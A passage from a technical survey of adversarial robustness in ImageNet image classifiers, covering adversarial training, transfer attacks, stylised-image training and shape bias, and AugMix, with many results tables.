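| Narrow, trained on PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
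| Wide, standard | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Wide, trained on FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Wide, trained on PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

Training on FGSM fails in the same way as one-step training on ImageNet, including higher accuracy on attacked images than on unaltered ones. Training on PGD somewhat lowers accuracy against FGSM but produces real resistance to the iterative attack.

Transfer attacks did much less damage. When Mądry and colleagues computed PGD attacks on a standard copy of the wide network, the PGD-trained network still labelled 86.0% of the images correctly, losing only about 1.5% of its correct answers. Attacks from the same surrogate reduced a second standard copy to 0.0% accuracy. Attacks from a PGD-trained surrogate reduced the robust network's accuracy to 64.2%, so the small loss depends on the attacker using a standard surrogate.

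### ImageNet networks at fifteen settings

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained and released a large family of ImageNet networks by this method. The "transfer" in the title refers to transfer learning, which means reusing a trained network for a new task. They found that robust networks were often better starting points than standard ones. For example, when they froze the network and retrained only its last layer for CIFAR-10, the best robust network reached 95.50% accuracy and the best standard one 81.29%.

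For research on attacks, the family is useful because only the architecture and the budget used in training, often called the radius, vary. Salman and colleagues trained every network from scratch for 90 passes through the data with the same settings. The attack took three steps, each two thirds of the radius in size. Clean accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, was as follows:

| Training radius | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50, 2× | Wide ResNet-50, 4× |
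|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 69.79 | 75.80 | 76.97 | 77.91 |
| L∞ 0.5/255 | 66.13 | 73.73 | 75.82 | – |
| L∞ 1/255 | 63.46 | 72.05 | 74.65 | – |
| L∞ 2/255 | 59.63 | 69.10 | 72.35 | – |
| L∞ 4/255 | 52.49 | 63.86 | 68.41 | – |
| L∞ 8/255 | 42.11 | 54.53 | 60.82 | – |
| L2 0.01 | 69.90 | 75.68 | 77.25 | 78.02 |
| L2 0.03 | 69.24 | 75.76 | 77.26 | 77.87 |
| L2 0.05 | 69.15 | 75.59 | 77.17 | 77.77 |
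| L2 0.1 | 68.77 | 74.78 | 76.74 | 77.64 |
| L2 0.25 | 67.43 | 74.14 | 76.21 | 77.10 |
| L2 0.5 | 65.49 | 73.16 | 75.11 | 76.52 |
| L2 1 | 62.32 | 70.43 | 73.41 | 75.51 |
| L2 3 | 53.12 | 62.83 | 66.90 | 69.67 |
| L2 5 | 45.59 | 56.13 | 60.94 | 65.20 |

Training at the smallest L2 radii barely reduces accuracy, and a few of these networks are slightly more accurate than their standard counterparts. ResNet-50 loses 12 points of accuracy at L∞ 4/255 and 21 points at 8/255.

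Training ResNet-50 against L2 changes of up to 3 lowers its accuracy on unmodified images about as much as training against L∞ changes of up to 4/255, although the two cover different changes. An L2 change of 3 is only about 2/255 per value when spread evenly across the image, but the attack can also concentrate it in a small area.

The measured drop in accuracy depends on which standard network is used for comparison. Salman and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 reaches 75.80%, but newer recipes with longer training and heavier augmentation bring the same architecture to about 80%. Compared with the newer networks, training at 4/255 lowers accuracy by 16 points instead of 12. The same applies to other architectures. The robust double-width ResNet-50 reaches 68.4%, which is 8.6 points below the 77.0% that Salman and colleagues report for a standard version and 13.1 below the 81.5% that Liu and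 colleagues list. Liu and colleagues' own robust ViT-B, a transformer, has a clean accuracy of 73.4%. That is 2.4 points below a standard ViT-B trained only on ImageNet, but 11.2 below one first trained on the much larger ImageNet-21K.

The smaller figure for ResNet-50 is the right one for isolating the effect of adversarial training, because the recipe is otherwise the same. The larger figure is relevant to someone choosing a network to deploy, who would compare the robust network with the best standard one available.

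### Why clean accuracy falls

Mądry and colleagues attribute this to network capacity. A robust classifier must not only separate the training images but also keep its decision boundary outside a whole box around each one, which can require a much more complicated boundary. On MNIST, their smallest networks could learn the ordinary task, but with PGD training they gave every image the same label. Larger networks could learn both tasks. On CIFAR-10, PGD training reduced clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the narrow network and 7.9 in the wide one.

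The ImageNet family fits this account. At an L2 radius of 3, the accuracy loss shrinks from 16.7 points for ResNet-18 to 13.0 for ResNet-50, 10.1 for the double-width version and 8.2 for the version four times as wide. Salman and colleagues also trained six other architectures at this radius, including ShuffleNet, a small network designed for phones, which lost 21.4 points.

A second explanation is that robust training removes useful information. Salman and colleagues give a toy example in which one pixel determines the class, with value 0 in one class and d in the other. A standard classifier can separate the classes perfectly, however small d is. But if d is smaller than ε, an attacker can make an image from either class look like the other, so a robust classifier has to ignore the pixel. They use the example to explain why some new tasks need networks with a small training radius, but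 it also applies to accuracy on ImageNet. Fine patterns of fur or fabric may help distinguish breeds or materials and still be faint enough for an attacker to erase.

Liu and colleagues found signs of this when they removed fine detail from images with a low-pass filter and then gradually restored it. Adversarially trained networks regained most of their accuracy from the coarse content alone, while standard networks kept improving as finer detail returned. The robust networks also did better on some images with unusual textures. A standard ResNet-50 classified 7.4% of stylised ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 13.2% for the robust version. On artworks and cartoons, the figures were 35.4% and 40.3%. But the robust version did worse on images with noise, blur and bad weather, scoring 15.3% against the standard network's 23.3% (the score is one minus the error relative to an old reference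 network).

Neither account implies that the whole loss is unavoidable. Adversarial training is also hard to do well, because it overfits and can fail completely from a poor starting point. Liu and colleagues and Singh and colleagues found changes to the training that raised clean and robust accuracy together, so earlier networks had not reached a fixed limit. Within each column of Salman and colleagues' results, though, a larger radius nearly always means lower clean accuracy, and better training has improved that trade-off without removing it.

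### What later recipes add

Liu and colleagues kept the three-step attack at 4/255 and tested additions from modern standard training. They worked mainly with Swin, a transformer that processes the image at progressively coarser scales. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the small version, Swin-S, as each addition joins the ones above it:

| Addition | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 48.7 |
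| Random changes to the images (RandAugment) | 74.5 | 49.7 |
| Blends of two images and their labels (Mixup) | 76.4 | 54.9 |
| Slightly softened labels | 76.9 | 55.4 |
| Weight averaging | 76.6 | 55.6 |

Mixup accounts for most of the improvement. Weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights from training as the final network's weights, adds only 0.2 points under AutoAttack. That difference could be chance, since Liu and colleagues tested on 1,000 images. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that had helped on smaller datasets, lowered robust accuracy here.

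Large-scale pretraining added little robustness, although descriptions of the recipe emphasize it. Starting from a network trained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K raised the robust accuracy of Swin-B from 57.3% to 57.4% and its clean accuracy from 76.6% to 77.5%. The main benefit was shorter training, because the pretrained network was about as robust after 100 passes through the data as one trained from scratch was at the end. Starting from the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, lowered the robust accuracy of ViT-B from 49.7% to 42.8%.

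Singh and colleagues replaced the first stage of the network with a short stack of overlapping convolutions, called a convolutional stem, which shrinks the image gradually. A vision transformer normally begins by cutting the image into separate squares of 16 by 16 pixels and converting each into a list of numbers in one step. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers, does the same with squares of 4 by 4. The stem adds few parameters, since it has only two convolutions in ConvNeXt and four in the transformer.

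They also started from a network that had completed standard training on ImageNet. This let them use heavy augmentation from the beginning, whereas ConvNeXt failed to train when they combined heavy augmentation with random initial weights. Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255, in per cent, with the changes again accumulating:

| Training | ConvNeXt-T | With stem | ViT-S | With stem |
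|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, light augmentation | 64.0 / 37.1 | 64.2 / 37.6 | 61.5 / 31.8 | 62.8 / 34.4 |
| Start from a standard network | 69.4 / 41.6 | 69.1 / 42.2 | 66.8 / 39.1 | 71.2 / 44.3 |
| Heavy augmentation | 71.0 / 46.5 | 69.1 / 47.5 | 65.2 / 39.2 | 69.9 / 44.0 |
| 300 passes instead of 50 | 72.4 / 48.6 | 72.7 / 49.5 | 69.2 / 44.0 | 72.5 / 48.1 |

For ConvNeXt-T, the training changes matter far more than the stem, which adds less than a point of robust accuracy in the final row. The stem adds four points for ViT-S. It helps most clearly against attacks not used in training. Singh and colleagues trained the final ConvNeXt-T only on L∞ attacks, but the stem still raised its accuracy under L2 attacks with a budget of 2 from 38.0% to 48.4%. They leave the reason open.

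The number of attack steps made little difference. With the stem, heavy augmentation and 50 passes, ConvNeXt-T reached a robust accuracy of 46.4% with one-step training and 47.5% with two-step training. One-step training had failed badly for Kurakin and colleagues, but they used budgets of up to 16/255. Mądry and colleagues observed that with small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD. The smaller budget of 4/255 therefore probably explains much of why one-step training worked better here, and starting from a trained network may also have helped.

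The next table compares networks trained for L∞ 4/255. The AutoAttack figures come from the 5,000 validation images that RobustBench uses. The clean accuracy figures come from all 50,000 validation images for Salman and colleagues' networks and the two largest networks, and from the same 5,000 for the rest.

| Network | Trained by | Parameters, millions | Clean, % | AutoAttack, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
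| ResNet-18 | Salman and colleagues | 12 | 52.5 | 25.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Salman and colleagues | 26 | 63.9 | 35.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50, 2× | Salman and colleagues | 69 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| ViT-S with stem | Singh and colleagues | 23 | 72.6 | 48.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T with stem | Singh and colleagues | 29 | 72.7 | 50.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Liu and colleagues | 89 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
| Swin-B | Liu and colleagues | 88 | 76.2 | 56.2 |
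| ConvNeXt-B with stem | Singh and colleagues | 89 | 75.2 | 56.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Liu and colleagues | 198 | 78.1 | 58.5 |
| Swin-L | Liu and colleagues | 197 | 78.7 | 59.6 |

ConvNeXt-T with the stem is about the size of ResNet-50 but 9 points more accurate on clean images and 15 points more under AutoAttack. Swin-L is more accurate on clean images than Salman and colleagues' standard ResNet-50, though it has almost eight times as many parameters. Liu and colleagues measured 62.3% for Swin-L under AutoAttack on their own 1,000 images, so gaps of two or three points between papers may come only from the choice of test images.

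These accuracies also hold only for the stated budget. The accuracy of the two-step version of ConvNeXt-B with the stem falls from 56.1% at 4/255 to 30.4% at 8/255. Training Singh and colleagues' network for another 25 passes at the larger budget brought its accuracy at 8/255 to 33.2% but lowered its clean accuracy by about four points, to 71.7%.

*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public ranking of more than 120 models across several tasks. The project discourages defences that rely on randomness or run an optimisation loop, because these often only make gradient-based attacks harder, according to a copy of its description on Ecosyste.ms. In the ImageNet ranking that Djilani and colleagues used to choose their targets, Liu and colleagues' Swin-L ranked first. An ensemble of a robust and a standard network came second with 58.50%, just ahead of Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L with 58.48%. Salman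 and colleagues' three networks ranked 17th, 18th and 21st.

### Black-box attacks on these networks

A high place in this ranking does not show how well a network resists transfer attacks, which Djilani and colleagues tested directly in *RobustBlack*. They attacked the 5,000 RobustBench images with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and counted any change in the predicted label as a success.

Their first experiment compared a standard ResNet-50 with Salman and colleagues' robust one under 13 attacks. Nine were transfer attacks that used a standard double-width ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Two others, BASES and TREMBA, combined several standard surrogates with queries to the target. BASES uses the target's responses to adjust the weights of ten surrogates, while TREMBA trains a perturbation generator on four surrogates and then searches among the generator's outputs. The last two, Square and SignFlip,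 used only queries.

All but two of the attacks fooled the standard network on more than 40% of images, but none fooled the robust network on as many as 17%. The table gives success rates in per cent for most of the attacks that use surrogates. Its last column comes from the second experiment, which applied 14 attacks to nine robust models.

| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
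|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 57.77 | 1.68 | 0.56 |
| Random resizing | 71.31 | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| Resizing and blur | 43.59 | 2.81 | 1.14 |
| Image mixing (Admix) | 77.90 | 2.68 | 0.87 |
| Random changes inside the surrogate (Ghost) | 64.53 | 1.69 | 0.49 |
| Many versions of the surrogate (LGV) | 90.11 | 2.92 | 1.03 |
| One perturbation for all images | 8.89 | 1.02 | 0.21 |
| BASES, with queries | 81.08 | 2.83 | 1.26 |
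| TREMBA, with queries | 89.56 | 3.56 | 1.25 |

The 17% limit therefore greatly understates the protection against transfer. Only Square came close to it. This attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that lower the target's confidence in the right answer. It succeeded on 16.05% of images for the robust ResNet-50 and 8.65% for Swin-L. None of the pure transfer attacks reached 3% on either network.

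Djilani and colleagues report inconsistent figures for LGV. Their introduction says its success rate falls from 87.39% to 2.17%, but the 87.39% matches a later experiment with a different surrogate. Two of their tables give 2.92% for the robust ResNet-50, and a third gives 1.33%. Even 2.92% is about a thirtieth of the success rate on the standard network.

More computation did not help the attacker much. When Djilani and colleagues quadrupled the effort of the two hybrid attacks, the success rate against the robust ResNet-50 was 2.56% for BASES and 5.24% for TREMBA. At the much larger perturbation budget of 16/255, they raised the number of steps in the momentum attack from 10 to 50. Its success rate rose from 88.79% to 93.79% on the standard network and from 10.52% to 12.67% on the robust one.

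These rates are probably low because standard and robust networks respond to different changes in an image. Djilani and colleagues computed the gradients of several surrogates and targets on 1,000 images and found that the gradients of robust targets were closer in direction to those of robust surrogates than to those of standard ones, even between very different architectures. The filtering experiment of Liu and colleagues suggests that this is because a perturbation computed on a standard network can work by disturbing fine detail, which a robust network uses much less. If this is right, attackers are limited by their choice of surrogate rather than by the strength of the attack. Consistent with this, adversarially trained surrogates considerably raise success rates against robust targets.

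### White-box robustness as a predictor

White-box robustness limits how often any transfer attack can succeed, because a transferred perturbation can fool the target only on images for which some harmful perturbation exists within the budget. If AutoAttack finds nearly all of these images, transfer attacks at 4/255 can make Swin-L misclassify at most about a quarter of the images it otherwise classifies correctly. The measured rates are far lower, around 1%. However, resistance to transfer attacks does not imply white-box robustness. The ensemble-trained Inception networks resisted the transfer attacks of 2017 but had almost no white-box robustness.

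Whether the more robust of two networks also resists transfer better is a separate matter, and Djilani and colleagues' results allow a check. The rates below are for the plain momentum attack and for resizing with blur, in per cent:

| Robust target | AutoAttack accuracy | Momentum, 4/255 | Blur, 4/255 | Momentum, 16/255 | Blur, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 25.3 | 1.28 | 2.26 | 12.40 | 18.49 |
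| ResNet-50 | 35.0 | 1.68 | 2.81 | 11.24 | 17.95 |
| Wide ResNet-50, 2× | 38.1 | 1.34 | 2.78 | 10.02 | 17.27 |
| ViT-S with stem | 48.1 | 0.89 | 1.69 | 6.26 | 10.38 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 55.8 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 4.20 | 7.50 |
| Swin-B | 56.2 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 3.72 | 6.93 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.5 | 0.49 | 1.07 | 4.35 | 7.39 |
| Swin-L | 59.6 | 0.56 | 1.14 | 3.43 | 6.84 |

Across the whole range, networks with higher AutoAttack accuracy are harder to fool with transfer attacks. At 4/255, however, Salman and colleagues' three networks do not follow this pattern. ResNet-18 has by far the lowest AutoAttack accuracy of the three but also the lowest transfer rates. The gap between 1.28% and 1.68% is only about 20 images in 5,000, so chance may explain part of it. At 16/255, the attacks succeed often enough for a clearer comparison, and the three networks do follow the pattern, although they still differ by only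 a percentage point or two.

The relation flattens at the high end. The L versions of ConvNeXt and Swin have more than twice as many parameters as the B versions and about three points higher AutoAttack accuracy, but they are not consistently more robust to transfer attacks. With resizing and blur at 4/255, both do slightly worse than the B versions. Djilani and colleagues also found that the downward trend in their plot ends at the four most robust models, and concluded that defences against black-box attacks are reaching diminishing returns.

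Part of the flattening may come from the measurements. The four largest networks are within four points of each other under AutoAttack, and success rates of about 1% can't fall much further. Success rates are higher at the larger budget of 16/255, but the four networks are still close together, so size does seem to add little once the training recipe is the same. The big drop comes between the older ResNets and the newer networks, which differ in architecture, augmentation and white-box robustness, and these results can't separate the effects of the three.

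Liu and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks with perturbations computed on other adversarially trained networks. Again, the targets with higher white-box robustness generally resisted transfer better. ConvNeXt did best among the convolutional networks and Swin among the transformers, as they had under white-box attack. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on the attacker using a standard surrogate, though the success rates do.

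The clearest exception in *RobustBlack* is the second-place ensemble, which was less resistant to several transfer attacks than Salman and colleagues' networks, probably because one of its two members is a standard network.

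## Training on stylised images

Liu and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks do somewhat better than standard ones on pictures in unfamiliar artistic styles. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, had already tested the reverse, training networks on restyled images and measuring how robust they became. They wanted to know whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects by shape or by texture, rather than to defend against attacks.

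### The cue-conflict test

A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's outline and its fur, so a correct label doesn't show which one a network used. Geirhos and colleagues made images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. They made them from pictures of objects in 16 everyday categories using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another. Ten people and four standard networks labelled the 1,280 images. The people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of the 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture.

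The score, called shape bias, ignores answers that match neither cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The test pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, did so 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. For a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's first choice was "Indian elephant". The networks had classified all the source pictures correctly, so they could recognise the shapes and textures when the two didn't conflict.

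The bias toward texture seems to come largely from the training data. Texture and shape rarely conflict in ImageNet photographs, and texture alone is enough to label most of them. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that networks trained on images whose texture and shape conflict learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture.

### How Stylized-ImageNet is made

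Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet to make texture useless for classification. They restyled each ImageNet photograph once, using the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and kept the photograph's label.

The method, AdaIN, first passes the photograph and the painting through a network that turns each into a stack of feature maps, which record where in the picture each visual feature occurs and how strongly. It then adjusts each of the photograph's maps to have the painting's mean and spread:

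AdaIN(x, s) = σ(s) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(s)

Here x is a feature map of the photograph, s is the matching map of the painting, μ is the mean over the map and σ is the standard deviation. A second network turns the adjusted maps back into an image. The mean and standard deviation describe how much of a feature the picture contains, but not where, so the layout of the photograph mostly survives while its colours and surfaces change. Geirhos and colleagues had used a slower method to make the cue-conflict test images, so a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet couldn't score well on them merely by learning one method's artefacts.

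*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* describes a check that textures in Stylized-ImageNet were no longer informative. The check used a modified ResNet-50 that sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. When trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, this network had the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of images. When trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet, it did so for 10.0%. The same change lowered the score of an unrestricted ResNet-50 only from 92.9% to 79.0%.

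### Three training schemes

Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in three ways, each time starting from a network already trained on ordinary ImageNet:

- SIN trained for 60 passes through the stylised images alone.
- SIN-IN trained for 45 passes through the stylised and ordinary images together, a set twice as large.
- The fine-tuned network started from SIN-IN's weights and trained for another 60 passes on ordinary images only, at a lower learning rate. Geirhos and colleagues called it Shape-ResNet.

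Attack papers often use SIN and SIN-IN as targets, and the two differ a great deal. The table adds measurements of the same networks from *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024). Corruption error is the average error over 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each relative to AlexNet's error, so lower is better. Accuracy on corrupted images is Gavrikov and Keuper's plain average over 19 kinds of corruption.

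| Training | Clean accuracy, % | Shape bias, % | Corruption error | Accuracy on corrupted images, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.13 | 22 | 76.7 | 41.12 |
| SIN | 60.18 | 81 | 77.3 | 39.76 |
| SIN-IN | 74.59 | about 33 | 69.3 | 46.91 |
| SIN-IN, fine-tuned | 76.72 | – | 73.8 | 43.55 |

Geirhos and colleagues give the shape bias only for the first two networks; the figure for SIN-IN comes from Gavrikov and Keuper.

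SIN loses 16 points of clean accuracy, SIN-IN loses 1.5, and the fine-tuned network gains 0.6. Since SIN began as a standard network, it must have lost much of its earlier ability to label ordinary photographs.

SIN has by far the highest shape bias but does no better than the standard network on corrupted images. That comparison is slightly unfair because SIN has a much lower clean accuracy. Dividing the accuracy on corrupted images by the clean accuracy gives 66% for SIN, 63% for SIN-IN, 57% for the fine-tuned network and 54% for the standard one. By this measure SIN is the most robust of the four, though SIN-IN labels more corrupted images correctly.

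The average also hides differences between types of damage. SIN's error is about ten points lower than the standard network's on random noise but 14 points higher on out-of-focus images. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that SIN may have come to depend on sharp edges, which blur removes. SIN-IN does better than the standard network on 13 of the 15 types of damage and slightly worse on the other two.

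### Why stylised training might stop a transfer attack

A perturbation limited to 16/255 per pixel value can add a faint pattern across the whole picture, but it can't redraw a cat's outline. If a standard surrogate classifies mostly by texture, its gradient should tend to produce patterns that imitate or disrupt texture. A target that makes little use of texture might then still classify the image correctly.

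Liang and Xiao (2023), in *StyLess*, offer some indirect support. They made variants of their surrogate, a standard ResNet-50, by changing the mean and spread of its internal feature maps, much as AdaIN does. When they ran an iterative attack on the surrogate, its loss rose much faster than the variants' did. They concluded that the attack increasingly relies on the surrogate's own style features, which other networks may not share. But iterative attacks tend to overfit the surrogate, so variants unrelated to style could have shown a similar gap.

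*Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020) raised the possibility that texture bias is a common cause of weakness to corruptions, new visual styles and adversarial perturbations. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that adversarial training makes networks more shape-biased. Gavrikov and Keuper found that this bias rises with the training budget, from 21% for a standard ResNet-50 to 37% after adversarial training at 0.5/255, 62% at 4/255 and 72% at 8/255. These results show that training for robustness to small perturbations also increases shape bias. A defender who trains on stylised images needs shape bias to increase robustness as well.

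There are good reasons to doubt that it does. Write T(x, s) for photograph x in the style of painting s. Training on stylised images then solves

min over θ of the average over (x, s, y) of L(f_θ(T(x, s)), y)

The objective for training on stylised images, unlike that of adversarial training, has no maximum over small perturbations, so the training set contains no attacked images. SIN-IN adds only the loss on the unaltered photographs. Because the objective does not limit how steeply the loss can rise around an image, a network could give the image the same label in every style and still assign a different label after a tiny, well-chosen change to the pixels.

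A network that recognises shapes can still be vulnerable to attack, because it has to find edges before it can find an outline, and a small perturbation can weaken real edges or add false ones. Gavrikov and Keuper found that SIN could still classify some images reduced to only their finest detail, while adversarially trained networks had almost no ability to do so. Attacks on ImageNet networks tend to alter this same fine detail.

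### White-box tests

Gavrikov and Keuper attacked all these networks with 40 steps of PGD at 0.5/255, an eighth of the budget that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. They chose a small budget because networks without adversarial training fail easily. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of correct answers that remained correct under the attack.

| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy, % | Accuracy under PGD, % | Correct answers kept, % |
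|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.15 | 18.39 | 24 |
| SIN | 60.18 | 12.33 | 20 |
| SIN-IN | 74.59 | 22.47 | 30 |
| SIN-IN, fine-tuned | 76.72 | 21.23 | 28 |
| Newer standard recipe (torchvision V2) | 80.34 | 39.90 | 50 |
| Adversarially trained at 0.5/255 | 73.74 | 65.11 | 88 |

SIN is less robust than the standard network, even after allowing for its lower clean accuracy. SIN-IN gains about four points. Adversarial training at the same tiny budget gains far more and lowers clean accuracy only slightly more than SIN-IN does. A modern training recipe with no stylised images also does much better than SIN-IN, with a shape bias of just 17%.

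Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, found the same order with a three-step attack. With a perturbation limit of 3/32, accuracy was 52.1% for the standard network, 39.6% for SIN and 53.9% for SIN-IN. With a limit of 3/16, it was 34.7%, 25.5% and 38.5%. These are presumably L2 limits, since L∞ changes of that size would leave a standard network with much lower accuracy. Joint training did make the network less sensitive to attacks, as the paper says, but the gain was only two to four points.

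A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019) computed one for each of the four networks, with an L∞ budget of 10/255, in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*. With its own pattern added to the 50,000 validation images, the standard network misclassified 92.5% of them, SIN 92.4%, SIN-IN 91.7% and the fine-tuned network 88.2%. These rates include images that the networks misclassify even without the pattern, but this hardly matters when so few are still classified correctly.

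Co and colleagues concluded that stylised training changes which features an attacker can exploit but does not make the network less exploitable. It could still give some protection against transfer, because a pattern fitted to a standard network's weak points may miss SIN's. In their tests, SIN resisted such patterns better than the other two networks. They also found that patterns computed on the fine-tuned network and on the standard one looked alike and had similar effects on every network they tried. The final training on ordinary images seems to have undone much of the effect of the stylised images.

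### Shape bias or variety of styles

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the gains on corrupted images to the network's greater reliance on shape, since rain or noise easily spoils a texture but leaves an object's outline fairly stable. However, stylised training both makes texture uninformative and shows the network a huge variety of appearances.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained a small ResNet on 20 ImageNet classes, using photographs, stylised photographs and edge maps, which are black-and-white line drawings that a program extracts from the photographs. Edge maps keep the shape and remove the texture without adding stylistic variety. All the networks finished with some training on ordinary photographs and had a clean accuracy of about 87%, so differences in clean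 accuracy don't distort the comparison. The middle columns show the number of answers on 100 cue-conflict images.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
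| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

The edge maps produced more shape answers than the stylised photographs but no gain on corrupted images. The blended images gave the best accuracy on corrupted images with few shape answers, and every set that included style transfer beat both sets that didn't. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the gain comes from the variety of styles, provided the images stay fairly close to natural photographs, and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Taking the styles from other ImageNet photographs instead of paintings worked nearly as well. The main pattern held with 200 classes and with several other architectures.

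Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on photographs and retrained only the few parameters that rescale its feature maps. Retraining on blurred images raised its accuracy on blurred images from 43.0% to 77.3%, and retraining on stylised images roughly doubled its shape answers. These results suggest that standard networks already have many of the useful features but give them little weight. If stylised training also works largely by reweighting existing features, a standard surrogate would share many features with SIN, which is another reason not to expect complete protection from transfer attacks.

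Later comparisons mostly support Mummadi and colleagues' findings. Across 48 differently trained ResNet-50s, Gavrikov and Keuper found that shape bias did not explain robustness to corruption, and that clean accuracy fell as shape bias rose. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that more shape bias usually accompanies better accuracy on images with changed styles but worse accuracy on noisy ones. SIN is an exception on noisy images, where it improved most.

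Two of Gavrikov and Keuper's networks show most clearly that a higher shape bias does not guarantee robustness to small adversarial perturbations. SIN has a shape bias of 81%, compared with 72% for the ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 8/255. Under the same PGD attack, SIN's accuracy is 12.3% and the adversarially trained network's is 52.6%, although the latter's clean accuracy is nearly six points lower.

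In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel ran AutoAttack on 144 networks and compared the results with the networks' scores on 105 tests, many of which measure how closely a network resembles human or animal vision. Average resemblance predicted robustness only weakly, but some individual tests predicted it much better, especially those that measure how a network processes texture. However, some of the networks were adversarially trained, and adversarial training changes both texture bias and robustness, so the correlation doesn't show that reducing texture bias by other means would make a network more robust.

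*Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization* (2022) criticises the cue-conflict test, arguing that its score ignores a large share of the test images and favours networks trained on style-transferred pictures. Geirhos and colleagues had tried a version without style transfer, in which they filled one object's silhouette with another object's texture. The standard networks' texture bias was weaker in that version, though the network trained on SIN still classified by shape more often than the standard ResNet-50.

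*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the forced choice between two cues and instead suppresses one kind of feature at a time. It finds that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, though less so with modern training and architectures. If that is right, the original argument for resistance to transfer attacks is somewhat weaker, because perturbations from a standard surrogate may work by disturbing small pieces of outline, which a network trained on stylised images still needs.

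## Training on augmented and mixed images

If stylised images help mostly because of their variety, as Mummadi and colleagues concluded, simpler changes to the training images might work as well. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) edits each image in several random ways and blends the results. Mixup and CutMix instead combine two images and their labels. Unlike adversarial training, these methods usually raise clean accuracy a little. They seem to do little to stop transfer attacks, although networks trained with mixup or CutMix make poor surrogates.

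### How AugMix alters an image

AugMix uses simple edits such as rotating the image, shifting it sideways or reducing the number of colour levels. A long series of edits gives variety but quickly degrades the image, so AugMix keeps each series short and averages several of them. For each image x, the trainer does the following:

1. Build three chains, each with one to three randomly chosen edits of random strength.
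2. Apply each chain to x separately, which gives three edited copies c₁, c₂ and c₃.
3. Draw three random weights that add up to 1, and blend the copies with them.
4. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1, and blend the result with the original.

The last two steps are

x_aug = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃

x_mix = m · x + (1 − m) · x_aug

Suppose one pixel value is 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the chains turn it into 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the blended value is 0.43. If m is 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.43, or about 0.50. The pixel has changed by 26/255, which is more than any of the usual attack budgets allows.

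The trainer makes two such images from each original and runs the network on all three. The network returns a list of class probabilities for each image: p for the original, and p₁ and p₂ for the altered versions. The loss is

L(p, y) + λ · JS(p; p₁; p₂)

JS(p; p₁; p₂) = ⅓ · ( KL[p‖M] + KL[p₁‖M] + KL[p₂‖M] ), with M = (p + p₁ + p₂)/3

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree. It is the average of KL[p‖M] over the three predictions p, where M is their mean and KL[p‖M] is the sum over all classes of p · ln(p/M). The coefficient λ sets the weight of JS in the loss.

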